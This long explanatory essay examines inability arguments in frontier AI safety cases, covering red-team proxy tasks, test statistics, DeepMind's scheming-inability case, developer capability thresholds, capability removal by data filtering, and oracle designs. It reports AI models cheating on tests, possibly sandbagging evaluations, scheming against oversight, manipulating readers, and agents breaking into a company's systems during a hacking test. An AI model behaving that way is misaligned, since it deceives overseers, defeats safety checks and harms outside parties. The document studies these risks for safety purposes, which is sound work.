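Anyone who relies on an AI's limits has to know that the limits are real. Nobody can yet work out what a large AI system can do by inspecting its internals, so developers test it and infer its limits from the tasks it fails. Engineers in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote that AI developers were largely relying, explicitly or not, on inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it is not capable of causing serious harm. Two years later, the leading developers had given up several of these arguments, and outside reviewers had found serious gaps in one of the most detailed.

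### From a list of harms to a failed test

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, or because he isn't someone who steals. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it.

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
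2. The red team designs substitute tasks (usually called proxy tasks), which are safe to run and which any system capable of those strategies should be able to do.
3. The developers fine-tune the system, meaning that they train it further on examples of people doing the tasks well, so that it does its best.
4. The system still fails.
5. The developers conclude that it could not carry out the strategies in the world, and that this will stay true while people are using it.

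Nobody can list every dangerous plan, so Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems it is trying to anticipate. To show this, a developer has to say who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed. The developer also needs evidence about how well the AI plans, because it might think of strategies that the red team missed.

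Goemans and colleagues shorten the list by starting with the least demanding attacks. In one of their examples, an AI helps someone with no security expertise find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the AI can't do that, they reason that it probably can't help with anything more sophisticated. This reasoning works for people, who mostly learn easy things before hard ones, but it is less safe for an AI with uneven abilities, which may fail at a beginner's task and succeed at an expert's. For attacks unlike any seen before, their inability argument depends on monitoring instead of testing. They propose that developers watch for such attacks after release and revise the safety case if any appear.

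Failure at a substitute task is informative only if the real strategy requires the same ability. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether an AI can open an account on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This task stands in for a strategy in which the AI earns money online and uses it to run more copies of itself. A system that can't open an account seems unlikely to be able to run a business, but a human accomplice could easily open the account for it, so failing the task wouldn't rule out the strategy.

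A substitute task can also be too easy. Easier tasks make the inability argument more cautious, but AI systems pass them sooner. In the trial with beginners described earlier, people with AI did not clearly do better at laboratory work, although AI systems were already beating expert virologists on written questions. A developer who had relied on the written test would have had to abandon the inability argument before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

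The conclusion must also stay true for as long as the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot help make a biological weapon when it is released, but keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Someone with their own copy could also train it on whatever the developers left out. Other people may write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in stages. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing easier versions of each task. A system that fails even these is probably several improvements away from being able to do the dangerous task.

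They rate the argument's maximum strength as "strong", because a large enough margin can make catastrophe very unlikely without support from other arguments. But they rate its scalability as "weak", because a system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by value, could probably also support itself and copy itself on the internet.

### Unable to scheme or unable to do harm

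An AI that wanted to take power would usually have to hide that it wanted to. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They write the chance of an unacceptable outcome from scheming as a product of three probabilities:

P(outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(outcome, if it schemes)

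Suppose the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a product of 0.006. Evidence that lowers the chance that the system can scheme from 0.3 to 0.03 makes the product ten times smaller. So does evidence that lowers the last probability from 0.1 to 0.01. Balesni and colleagues call an argument that the system cannot scheme "scheming inability", and an argument that its schemes could not succeed even if nobody tried to stop them "harm inability".

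To scheme, a system has to realise that someone with opposing goals can interfere with its plans, see that it should therefore play along for now, escape their oversight or change their minds, and then do so. These are fairly specific abilities, so developers can test for them without listing every weapon or target. However, a system that cannot scheme can still do harm. Researchers have trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, and such a model needn't be able to think of the plan itself. A criminal could also do harm with a system that has no plans of its own.

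Harm inability fits the strategy of relying on limits better, because it applies even to a system that is scheming as hard as it can. It also requires more tests. Besides the usual ones for hacking and weapons, Balesni and colleagues want developers to test whether a system could sabotage the safety controls on other AI systems, fake the results of safety research, or persuade a powerful person to do something extreme.

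A harm inability argument can be limited to one setting. For example, a superhumanly persuasive model cannot persuade anyone if its only job is to sort text into categories. But the model still has the ability to persuade, and the developers have only removed the opportunity to use it, which is containment. The argument fails as soon as someone gives the model a different job.

Later work has the same ambiguity. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims and arguments in them. They put inability under "capability-limited" claims, which developers support with "capability-oriented" arguments. Both groups have a control-based branch, for outside restrictions such as having no internet connection, and an intrinsic branch, for properties of the model itself. The intrinsic branch includes both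 lacking knowledge and being trained to refuse harmful requests.

That grouping combines missing abilities with trained refusals, which are very different, though it may suit someone checking whether a safety case is complete. Their example of an intrinsic argument is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and they support it by saying that training makes the system refuse. More training can remove a refusal, so only a missing ability could support such a broad claim, and only if nobody could train the ability in.

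### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose a system attempts a substitute task 100 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.03. A system with a success rate above about 3 per cent would fail all 100 attempts less than one time in twenty, so 3 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. For other numbers of attempts, if all of them fail, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

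A test that puts an upper bound of 3 per cent on a system's success rate doesn't rule out about 30 successes if users then make 1,000 attempts. The true number may be much lower, or zero.

| Failures in testing, with no successes | Upper bound on success per attempt | Successes in 1,000 later attempts, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

If a single success would be a catastrophe, the requirement is far stricter. To be 95 per cent confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, a developer would need to see the system fail about 58,000 times in a row. Balesni and colleagues give misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 opportunities as an example of what testing may miss. A hundred tests have a 1 per cent chance of catching it, but it would happen about 100 times in a million opportunities.

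An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. This matters most when the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as they usually can when breaking into a computer.

These figures assume independent attempts, which tests rarely provide. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten tasks tried ten times each, and the system either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The repeated tries then add no information, so the developer has only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks that the system can do rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent. Even 100 different tasks support a conclusion only about tasks of the same kind. If the red team never thought of a certain type of attack, a longer run of failures at other types does not show whether that one would work.

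### Better attempts and more attempts

More tests give a more precise estimate of how often a system succeeds when run the way the developers ran it, but an attacker may run it differently. A few tests with a good set-up can show more about the danger than many with a clumsy one. Suppose a system succeeds once in 10,000 attempts with a clumsy set-up, but one time in five with good tools and well-chosen instructions. A tester who makes 10,000 attempts with the clumsy set-up has a 63 per cent chance of seeing any success. A tester with the good set-up has an 89 per cent chance after ten attempts.

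How well developers elicit a system's abilities matters more than how many times they test it. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features, but no number of extra runs with the standard software would have revealed this.

Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as the best available method. The red team does the task itself, and the developers train the system to imitate the red team. If the system still fails, that is good evidence that it can't do the task, at least in the way people do it. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, and a system that never happens to find a good approach gets no reward to learn from.

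Imitation can also hide an ability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that solves physics problems well by writing simulations. If developers train it only on worked solutions that use algebra, it will use simulations less often and may do worse than before. The developers would then have measured how well it solves physics problems with algebra and mistaken that for its full ability in physics. Training may also fail because there were too few examples or because the training process went wrong.

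Developers can never be sure that they have found the best set-up, but they can estimate how far they may have fallen short. If better scaffolding usually raises scores by a certain amount in the year after a model's release, they can add that amount to today's score. Balesni and colleagues accept such extrapolation in place of a test that reaches the system's true maximum. This is harder to do for a task the system has always failed, because there is no score to add to. Developers can instead break the task into smaller steps that the system sometimes gets right. Advanced systems may also be able to hold back in tests without anyone noticing, a possibility that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) takes seriously.

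Some inability arguments don't need elicitation. Balesni and colleagues point out that anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early language model, was built can tell that it cannot process sound. It takes in only text, so no instruction could get it to process audio. This argument is much stronger than one based on failed tests. But few dangerous abilities are tied to a visible part of the design in this way, and a highly autonomous system might get another program to transcribe the sound.

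### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a system would need both to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of its own circumstances and of how people oversee it. DeepMind tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have what it would need to cause such harm.

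If stealth and awareness are both necessary, a developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. A developer who is 90 per cent sure that a model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks awareness can be 99 per cent sure that it lacks at least one, provided the two judgements are independent. But if one mistake, such as poor elicitation, could have spoiled both sets of tests, the developer's combined confidence may be little higher than 90 per cent.

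*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month attempt to find flaws in DeepMind's argument. The six reviewers worked on it about one day a week and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and stating some of its weaknesses, but questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody had to hide either change, because the companies' ordinary checks let it through.

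How much these examples weaken the argument depends on what counts as severe harm. The reviewers complained that DeepMind's paper did not define it, so they chose their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion. The losses from CrowdStrike's mistake exceed that, but those from Knight Capital's do not. In other work DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and neither accident comes close to that. Still, the examples show that one accepted change to important software can do a great deal of damage very quickly, so an AI that wrote such a change would need to deceive its code reviewers only once.

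DeepMind justified requiring such a high level of stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so it should stop an AI with less skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to check, and many copies may make the same mistake at once.

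The reviewers judged that the tests provided moderate evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. It was unclear, for example, whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and a long-term memory, and how widely Google, with about 185,000 employees, would use Gemini. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini. They held it to the standard for a real decision, which may be too harsh if the case was only a research exercise.

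A later safety case started from DeepMind's and added safeguards such as monitoring. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the remaining doubts, including that tools and accumulated context might make a model stealthier than it was in tests. It argues that many of these doubts would defeat a case based on inability alone, but matter less when the case relies mainly on safeguards. It also finds strong reasons to remove the inability argument entirely. A real inability would still protect people if the safeguards failed, so the suggestion to remove the argument reflects low confidence in this particular argument.

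### "High", "cannot rule out" and "Critical"

The largest developers decide in advance which abilities would worry them and publish thresholds for each. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch how such thresholds can support an inability argument. A developer breaks the claim that the system can't cause serious harm into red lines and presents evidence that the system has not crossed any of them. Buhl and colleagues say they are not claiming that such an argument would be sound, even for near-future systems.

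OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The two most serious levels are High and Critical. In June 2025 the company warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It did the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity.

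OpenAI gave these precautionary ratings once it could no longer support the claim that an ability was absent, without waiting for someone to demonstrate the ability. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence, as the condition of knowledge requires. But it also means that the date of a rating doesn't show when the ability arrived. These claims may have lapsed quickly partly because of growing caution, or because the tests were too weak to establish whether the ability was present.

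A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

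By 1 September OpenAI had changed its wording, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a web browser and an operating system, both well defended, and it broke through both.

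One working attack is enough to show that a model can attack, but no number of failed attempts can prove an inability claim. This is partly why OpenAI could go from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days.

| Claim about the company's most capable models | What happened to it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: below High in biology | dropped as a precaution | July 2025 |
| OpenAI: below High in cybersecurity | dropped as a precaution | February 2026 |
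| OpenAI: below Critical in cybersecurity | first doubted, then disproved by tests | August and September 2026 |
| Anthropic: below CB-1 | no longer true of Claude Opus 5.5 | by September 2026 |
| Anthropic: below CB-2 | still stands for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 |

Models reached the two cybersecurity levels about seven months apart. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The remaining claim, that the model has not reached CB-2, is about the more extreme ability, which one would expect to arrive later. It is also harder to test, because nobody can safely try the real task and there are few past cases to base a substitute test on. The claim therefore probably rests more on expert judgement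 than a claim about hacking does.

OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it had to pause the work that did not meet its new security rules. It later required new tests of Astra models' alignment before wider internal use. If the company had relied on the model's inability alone, it would have had no protection during the days or weeks before the August tests.

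OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating, relying on safeguards to justify the release. One of these is training the model to refuse, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. These safeguards belong to other safety strategies, but testing them raises the same statistical problem. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, OpenAI concedes that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

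### Halfway through a network

Clymer and colleagues' margin of safety requires measuring how far a system is from a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for hacking with a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. One model completed 16 steps on average. Soon afterwards, a successor completed all 32 in three of ten attempts.

Models that average 16 steps out of 32 can have very different abilities. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that gets each step right 95.3 per cent of the time will average 16 steps and complete the whole network in about 22 per cent of attempts. Raising its reliability to 96.3 per cent per step increases that to 30 per cent. Another model that always completes 16 steps and always fails the seventeenth has the same average but never finishes, though it may need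 only one new skill to do so.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so neither picture is exact. A developer would learn more from where each attempt stopped than from the average. Even the successor's result is imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Those successes are enough to refute a claim that the model cannot do the task, but ten attempts are far too few to establish how dangerous it is.

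### When a system cheats in its test

When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task. METR's estimate was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these attempts. The gap is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

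Neither way of scoring is obviously correct, because a model that cheats might or might not have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in 10, cheats in 30 and fails in 60. Its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. Someone comparing how useful two models are might reasonably count cheating as failure, but an inability argument has to assume the worst and count it as success, unless the test is run again in a way that makes cheating impossible.

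The choice of estimate could decide whether development continues. In the previous section's example, developers planned to stop when a model's horizon reached 250 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is far below that threshold on the lower estimate and above it on the higher one.

Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking test and added tempting targets in the simulated security systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. OpenAI modelled the temptation on the cyberattack of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking the same hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A score that recorded only whether those agents had solved the assigned problems would have left out the break-in, and might have counted as evidence that they were not very good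 at hacking.

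## Removing abilities on purpose

Developers can decide which ability would be dangerous and try to build the system without it, instead of waiting to see what the system turns out to be bad at. They would still have to prove that the ability was gone, but they would be less likely to restore it by accident.

### Too little or too much

When developers restrict an AI's intellect, speed, memory or information, Bostrom calls it stunting. According to IEET's summary of his book, he thinks this leads to a dilemma, because an AI with too many handicaps is just more unintelligent software, while one with too few may be clever enough to overcome them. *Superintelligence 13* adds that in the second case he fears the AI will improve itself until nobody can control it.

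Developers can easily restrict an AI to slow hardware and a small memory, but the AI would escape both limits if it copied itself to a better computer. Slowness also delays a plan without preventing it. If developers slow an AI down a hundredfold, a plan that would have taken a week would take about two years, which helps only if somebody notices the plan in that time.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for safer AI, explains why training an AI purely to imitate people wouldn't cap its intellect at the human level. The AI would be imitating almost everyone who has ever written anything, so it would know far more than any one person. It could also use software tools and run as millions of copies that exchange information much faster than people can talk.

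Bostrom's dilemma is hardest to avoid if intelligence is a single quantity that developers can only raise or lower. Real systems have uneven abilities, so it might be possible to remove one ability and keep the rest. Restricting information looks like the best way to do this, since a system learns different subjects from different texts.

### What a clever mind can infer

Bostrom considered an AI that receives only facts about peptide chemistry, the study of short chains of the building blocks of proteins. He doubted that limiting its data this way would keep it ignorant. The data might have implications that their collectors never noticed, or bear on other fields in ways nobody understands, and a powerful AI might work out a good deal by reasoning alone.

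Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) turns this worry into a thought experiment by putting humans in the AI's place. The people in the story are much cleverer on average than real people. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, in a pattern that encodes a picture. More pictures follow years apart, so scientists have plenty of time to study each one. They work out the physics of the senders' world and realise that they are living in a computer simulation run by beings who think far more slowly. They hide how much they have understood and eventually gain power over those beings. Yudkowsky argues that people would seem just as slow and careless to an AI. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

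But considering a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. For an apple falling on Earth, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. A webcam frame is only a few thousand pixels across, so no reasoner could use such frames to tell which theory was right. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says only that general relativity would be among the candidates. An AI in that position would need better data before it could rely on its guess.

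An AI that knew the laws of physics would still not know everything that follows from them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the laws are short enough that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle reveal them, but that calculating the exact behaviour of a group of molecules from them takes an impossible amount of computation. Other facts don't follow from any law. A password of eight random letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, and knowing peptide chemistry doesn't help an AI work out which. Withholding data therefore hides arbitrary facts, such as passwords and the names of guards, better than it hides general principles. However, an AI that can talk to people may ask them for the arbitrary facts.

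A mild version of what Bostrom warned about has already happened in real systems. Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the developers of GPT-2 trained it on English documents and then found that it could manage some basic French. It needed no brilliant deduction to learn this, because the English texts quoted a few scraps of French that nobody had thought important.

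### Leaving a subject out of training

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet. Filtering means removing texts about an unwanted subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts on biology related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone can download a copy and train it further.

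O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the documents. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a short final stage. A gentler filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage, which roughly halved the number removed there. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

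The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. They had to repair the test first, because always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25 per cent. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not seem to hurt their performance in other subjects or in common-sense reasoning.

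The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models that had received only later safety treatment. This was still only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and the researchers say that anyone who could do this much could cheaply do more. They think good teaching material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The existing set of questions and texts, which covers only harmless substitutes, cost over $200,000 to make.

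The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology written by another AI. This often raised the models' scores on the real questions, perhaps because the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Discarding whole documents wastes useful training text, because an article about indoor farming might contain only one sentence about salmonella. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related field of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the reduction was equivalent to only about 30 times less computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical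 exams, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Another approach trains the model on the unwanted subject but controls which parameters store what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge in place.

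Labelling mistakes weaken this method less than they weaken filtering. Shilov and colleagues tested it by trying to remove knowledge of Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through without a label. Effectiveness declined more slowly when parameters were reserved for Spanish, because unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed those parameters.

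| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Cost to other abilities | Retraining on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | biology related to weapons | none observed | withstood 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | medicine | slight loss in biology | needed 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | biology | 6% more computing power for the same general ability | caught up after 92 million tokens |

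Shilov and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary filters. A model trained without the biology articles caught up after 85 million tokens. When they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, catching up took 92 million, the same as with reserved parameters, but the model lost those three subjects too.

Shilov and colleagues note that the small language model used as a filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but that more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even a filter that catches 98 per cent may miss too much. If 1 per cent of a 500-billion-token collection concerned a forbidden subject, the filter would miss about 100 million tokens. That is slightly more than Shilov's much smaller model needed to relearn biology, although scattered passages probably teach less than concentrated retraining.

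It is uncertain whether filtering would work on the most advanced systems. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model was tiny by current standards. They warn that the trend could reverse, because larger models can learn from fewer examples and might pick up a whole subject from the few passages a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models but say these were weaker than other public models of similar size.

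### Making a finished model forget

Filtering requires developers to train a new model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to remove a subject from an existing model, which would be far cheaper. RMU, a leading method, trains the model so that its internal representations of the unwanted subject turn into noise while those of other subjects stay the same.

So far, unlearning has proved fragile. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model caught up after 13 million tokens of retraining, about a seventh of what their own method withstood. Rathi and Radford found an even wider gap in their largest model, and the gap grew with model size. Before retraining, their unlearned model had looked the most ignorant, predicting medical text much worse than the filtered models did. A developer who tested for ignorance only before release would therefore have chosen the less durable method.

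Knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. Its effect soon faded when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A company that trained a model on its own documents might undo circuit breaking without realizing it.

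A likely explanation, which *Deep Ignorance* quotes from earlier research, is that training a finished model further usually adds a thin "wrapper" over its abilities and leaves them intact. If so, unlearning produces something closer to a trained refusal than to a capability limit.

Developers might get round this by training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's behaviour, without access to the knowledge underneath. Rathi and Radford report that this method has matched the results of training only on harmless text. However, researchers have tried it only on models of up to 500 million parameters, and it loses some of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

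### Facts, skills and open books

Filtering and unlearning both depend on identifying which texts concern the unwanted subject. This is fairly easy for medicine but may be impossible for planning. Recipes, histories, detective novels and computer programs all show someone arranging steps towards a goal, and a filter that removed them all would leave a model very little to learn from. When Rathi and Radford removed more and more of their training text, up to half of it, their models became worse at everything.

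The same problem came up in the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*. One reader proposed keeping an AI away from taboo subjects such as chip design and programming languages. Another replied that understanding structured instructions is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI might reinvent programming inside its own memory.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models sometimes became easier to misuse. None of these studies tried to remove planning, which is a skill rather than a fact or a tendency. But planning, like a tendency, appears throughout human writing, so filtering may not work well for it either. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing long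 tasks, so a model could become good at planning without reading about it.

Filtering might still weaken a general skill by removing facts the skill depends on. Rathi and Radford suggest leaving out texts about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, to make scheming harder. A system that had never read about such tests could not recognise one from memory, though a clever system might still work out that it was being tested.

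A model that lacks a fact can also look it up. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked their models the questions with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking helped, because it made the models worse at using even the information they were given. But no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

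How serious this is depends on where the danger comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper for a model could have read it without the model. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' parameters private. Such a company could leave a sensitive subject out of training and let only trusted customers connect the model to a library about it.

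An AI with plans of its own would not need a human to fetch the paper. If it had a search engine, it might find the missing knowledge in a few seconds. Filtering meets the no-substitute condition only for information that the AI cannot find elsewhere, and keeping an AI away from a search engine is containment. A search might help much less with practical skills that no text fully conveys, but filtering text is also less relevant to those skills.

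### Systems that only answer questions

Developers can also leave an ability out of a system's design, whatever the system knows. The oldest proposal of this kind is an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. It cannot act directly, so it could know how to empty a bank account but have no means of sending the instruction. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

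An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. If it cares about what happens there, it can choose the answer that will make its reader do what it wants. For example, if someone asks how to cure a disease, it might recommend a treatment that requires people to build it a larger computer.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later suggested two ways to make manipulation harder. One is to let the oracle choose only from a short list. Picking one of eight proposed drugs conveys three bits of information, far too little for a persuasive speech or a design with a hidden flaw. This works as long as the oracle cannot coordinate its choices across many questions, and it is useful only if people can write the list themselves.

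Their other idea is to hide some of the oracle's answers at random and later reward it for how accurate those answers were. The oracle gets no reward for answers people read, so if it cared only about reward, it would gain nothing by influencing its readers. This removes its reason to manipulate people but leaves its ability to do so, and would not protect them from an oracle that had come to care about something else.

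Users can give an oracle the missing ability to act by following its advice, or by connecting it to a program that does so automatically. Developers have already done this with less powerful systems. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT as a chatbot and later added ChatGPT agent.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to build a question-answering system, called Scientist AI, that never develops goals. One part of the system proposes theories that explain what it has observed. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. For example, it might estimate a 12 per cent probability that a drug will damage the liver.

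Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways of affecting the world. They aim to eliminate the goals and to limit the system's effects on the world to the probabilities it reports. The system's theories and data imply one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system would report that number and could not choose another for its effect. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not store a plan.

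A forecast can still change what happens, even if the system making it has no preference about the outcome. If people trusted the system enough, its prediction about an election might decide the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the system did not exist, so that its influence plays no part in the answer.

Scientist AI is not a clear example of relying on an AI's limits. Removing an AI's goals is closer to alignment, and restricting its effects on the world is closer to containment. Strictly speaking, only reducing its intelligence would limit its capabilities, but Bengio and colleagues want their system to be highly intelligent. It would have to understand planning and deception very well to predict people who plan and deceive, so the argument for its safety fails if it acquires goals.

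In a newer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is unlikely. They describe two precautions. First, the training data would record most texts as claims that somebody made, not as facts. A sentence expressing a wish to survive would then be evidence about whoever wrote it, and the system would have less reason to imitate the wish. Second, training would never reward a prediction based on what happened after people used it.

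They then prove, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite a safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 such errors, and each had a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. A hidden goal could produce all 20 together, so the proof depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training favours such a goal. The proof also assumes a method for separating claims from facts, but the paper gives only the requirements for one.

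The proof does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor or build it into an agent. The 2025 proposal already acknowledged that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The whole system would then have a goal even though the predictor itself would still have none.

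To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the danger of each answer and withhold any that seemed too risky. Such a copy could also check agents built by other developers. For instance, *AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. Independent verification and operational controls would supplement the forecast. These protections work only where people install them, and someone with a private copy of Scientist AI could leave the check out. Bengio and colleagues accept that laws and treaties have to back up technical measures.

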